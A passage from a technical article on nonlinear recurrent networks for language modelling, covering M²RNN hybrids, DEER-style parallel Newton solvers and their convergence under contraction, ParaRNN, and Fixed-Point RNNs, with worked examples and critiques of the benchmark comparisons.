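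| Mamba-2 hybrid, one M²RNN layer | 13.01 | 65.3% | 55.2% | 13.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, one M²RNN layer | 13.07 | 65.8% | 54.2% | 30.4 |

The M²RNN hybrid clearly beats the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, but is only slightly ahead of the Mamba-2 hybrid on the first three measures. Mamba-2 can't even track parity, so state tracking is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Replacing one layer with an M²RNN layer raised the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, by 7 points but lowered the Mamba-2 hybrid's by almost 6. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

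Its ablations suggest that older nonlinear networks did badly at language more because of small states and missing gates than because of nonlinearity. A 410-million-parameter tanh network with a state of 1,360 numbers had a perplexity of 33.5. Adding a gate lowered this to 27.0, enlarging the state to 86,016 numbers lowered it to 26.4, and doing both lowered it to 23.0. The paper calls state size the main factor, although the gate helped almost as much on this text.

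Nonlinear recurrences are slower because their steps have to run one after another. When the context grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, a model made only of M²RNN layers trained at a third of its original speed. The backward pass also has to store the state at every step. Using a single M²RNN layer avoids most of the slowdown, and made the Mamba-2 hybrid slower by only about 1% at 4,000 tokens and 8% at 16,000.

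### Solving for all the states at once

*M²RNN* runs its recurrence sequentially, but there are ways to run nonlinear networks in parallel. *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (2023) introduced one called DEER. It starts with a guess for every state in the sequence and improves all the guesses together. If f is the network's update at step t and Jₜ is its Jacobian at the old guess, each pass computes

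```
new sₜ = f(old sₜ₋₁) + Jₜ(new sₜ₋₁ − old sₜ₋₁)
```

Each pass replaces the nonlinear function with a linear approximation around the old guess, as in Newton's method. The new guesses then follow an affine recurrence with Jₜ as the transition matrix, so a parallel scan can compute them. For a linear RNN the approximation is exact, so one pass is enough. A nonlinear network needs several passes, and each has the stability problems of a linear RNN.

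The tanh unit with w = 2 shows what can go wrong. Here it starts from 0.5, and the solver begins by guessing either 0 or 1 for every later state:

| Step | True state | Guess 0, first pass | Guess 1, first pass | Guess 1, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 1.523 | 0.930 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 3.046 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 0.956 | 6.093 | 0.958 | 0.956 |

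With a guess of 0, the slope is 2, so the approximate states double at every step and reach about 400,000 by step 20, although the true state never exceeds 1. With a guess of 1, the slope is 0.14, so errors shrink quickly and two passes are enough for three correct decimals. The solver would recover from the guess of 0 in this example, because tanh is flat at such large values. But on a sequence of more than about 130 steps, the first pass would overflow 32-bit floating-point numbers.

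### Why contraction makes the solver fast

Each pass makes at least one more state exact, so in exact arithmetic DEER needs at most as many passes as there are steps. That would be slower than running the network normally. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, show when it needs far fewer. Their theorem uses the largest Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a small error grows along the sequence:

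```
λ = limit of (1/T) log ‖J_T … J₂J₁‖ as T grows
```

Errors shrink on average when λ is negative and grow when it is positive. If they grow, a guess can satisfy nearly every equation and still be badly wrong. Suppose the first state is off by 0.001 and every later state follows exactly from the one before. The total error in the equations is then at most about 0.001, but the last states may be far from the true ones.

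The theorem bounds a number √μ, which is roughly the smallest possible ratio between the error in the equations and the error in the states. If errors grow or shrink at a steady rate, then

```
(e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1)  ≤  √μ  ≤  min(e^(−λ(T−1)), 1)
```

√μ is at least 0.095 at any length when λ = −0.1, but below 10⁻⁴³ at 1,000 steps when λ = 0.1. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the error always shrinks at a fixed rate per pass, up to a factor that can grow exponentially with length. If the dynamics are contractive enough to keep this factor independent of length, computing time grows only as (log T)², given enough processors.

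Their experiments match the theory. In random tanh networks run for 1,000 steps, the number of passes rose sharply as λ crossed zero. On an H100 graphics card, DEER was about ten times faster than sequential computation on the contractive side and about ten times slower on the chaotic side. DEER needed 30,000 passes for 30,000 steps of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, but only three for a stable system that reconstructs the Lorenz state from measurements.

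However, contraction on average is enough for the solver, so a norm limit of 1 at every point is stricter than necessary. Gonzalez and colleagues also simulated a randomly jostled particle in a landscape with two wells. The dynamics are stable inside each well and unstable between them, like the tanh unit with two stable points. λ was −0.0145, and the number of passes grew more slowly than the sequence length. A network that corrects errors can therefore be expansive between its stable states and still train in parallel, as long as it spends most of its time near them.

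But nothing guarantees this behavior throughout training. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the Jacobian products in DEER and its variants diverge on systems whose dynamics are unstable on average. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) develops versions of DEER that limit how far each pass can move the guess. It also introduces quasi-DEER, which keeps only the diagonals of the Jacobians because multiplying full ones takes compute that grows with the cube of the state size. Each quasi-DEER pass takes less compute, but the method needs more passes. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) finds that DEER and quasi-DEER took similar time on small GRUs, and that quasi-DEER could also run at sizes where DEER could not.

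### ParaRNN

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of approximating its Jacobian. They made the state weight matrices of a GRU and an LSTM diagonal. As a result, no coordinate of the state directly affects another within the GRU layer, and the LSTM's Jacobian splits into small blocks. Three Newton passes were enough both before and after training, and their code ran up to 665 times faster than a simple sequential version. At 2.9 billion parameters, a training step took 326 milliseconds for the GRU, 393 for Mamba-2 and 267 for a transformer.

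At 7 billion parameters, the LSTM and GRU reached perplexities of 9.16 and 9.19, between Mamba-2's 8.62 and the transformer's 9.55. On parity, a single-layer LSTM and a single-layer GRU were both 100% accurate, while Mamba-2 was close to chance. Training and test sequences all had length 100, so the parity test didn't measure length generalization.

In the language models, Danieli and colleagues clipped the norms of the state weights to 0.5 to prevent overflow on long sequences. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the fast convergence to this clipping. For most of the synthetic tasks, Danieli and colleagues set the limit to 0.9, but they removed it for parity because it made the task harder to solve. This fits the tanh example, where a weight of 0.9 makes both states fade. Because the 7-billion-parameter language models used clipping and the parity model did not, the success on parity is not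 evidence that those language models can track state.

*M²RNN* objects that diagonal weights substantially reduce expressivity and that the number of passes a new design needs isn't known in advance. Danieli and colleagues respond to the first objection by saying that later layers mix the coordinates, and they acknowledge the second.

### Repeating a linear layer until it settles

Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, also use repeated passes, but to obtain a dense linear transition from a cheap diagonal one. Leaving out some scaling, each pass computes

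```
new hₜ = Λ(new hₜ₋₁) + Quₜ + (I − Q)(old hₜ)
```

where Λ is diagonal, Q mixes the coordinates, and uₜ comes from the input. Each pass is a diagonal linear RNN, so a scan can run it in parallel. Once the states stop changing, the old and new hₜ are equal, and rearranging gives hₜ = Q⁻¹Λhₜ₋₁ + uₜ. The matrix Q⁻¹Λ is generally dense, so the repeated layer can express changes that a single diagonal layer can't.

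Movahedi and colleagues prove that if Λ and I − Q both have norms below 1, each pass shrinks the distance between any two guesses, so the passes converge to a unique answer. Their proof assumes that the matrices don't change with the input and that the input is scaled by I − Λ.

This condition rules out the reversals that parity needs. Suppose h is a single number, the previous state is 1, the input is 0 and Λ = 0.5. With Q = 0.5, the passes give 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, approaching 1. To turn the state into −1, Q has to be −0.5. The solution of the equation is then −1, but the passes give 0.5, 1.25, 2.375 and keep growing. More generally, if Λ has positive entries, as in their model, the condition forces every eigenvalue of the dense transition to have a positive real part.

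An early version of the paper builds Q from factors I − 2αuuᵀ, where u is a unit vector and α is between 0 and 1, and states that I − Q remains contractive. For a single factor, I − Q has norm 2α, so it is contractive only if α is below ½. Q has a negative eigenvalue only if α is above ½, so a single factor can't both keep I − Q contractive and give Q the negative eigenvalue that a reflection needs.

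The model nevertheless learned A₅ and S₅, which contain such reversals, probably because the tested version isn't linear. Movahedi and colleagues let Q and several other parts depend on the previous output. When all the tested parts depended on the previous state, accuracy at copying text twice as long as in training rose from 11% to 94%. But this dependence removes the guarantee that the answer is unique. Parallel and sequential computation gave different results early in training but agreed once the model was fully trained.

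On A₅, accuracy fell when training allowed fewer than 16 passes, one for each symbol in the sequence, but training with a random number of passes averaging four worked well. If the number of passes had to grow in proportion to sequence length, total computation would grow with the square of the length. On arithmetic with brackets, the model scored 0.280 on the scaled measure and settled after about 20 passes. Movahedi and colleagues list DeltaNet at 0.200, but its best run in Grazzi and colleagues' table reached 0.260, so the model's advantage over DeltaNet may be small.

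### Separating nonlinearity from other differences

None of the language-model comparisons isolates the effect of the nonlinearity. Gated DeltaNet's state is three times as large as M²RNN's, which gives Gated DeltaNet an advantage in retrieval. *M²RNN* also doesn't test a language model with the wider eigenvalue range. ParaRNN's networks differ from Mamba-2 in their gates, state sizes and surrounding layers.

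Even removing the tanh from M²RNN wouldn't be a clean test. The transition would become fI + (1 − f)W, and since W is the same for every token, these matrices would all commute. The linear version would therefore lose the ability to track S₅ as well as error correction, and either loss could lower accuracy. The token-gated and state-gated networks of Chung and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their gates, but the experiments covered only small groups.

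A fair test on language would compare M²RNN with a linear network that has the same state size and can apply a different dense matrix, of norm at most 1, for each token. If the linear network matched M²RNN on short programs but fell behind on long ones, accumulated error would be the likely cause. If it fell behind even on short ones, the cause would more likely be a difference in what the networks learn in training or in how well they store information.
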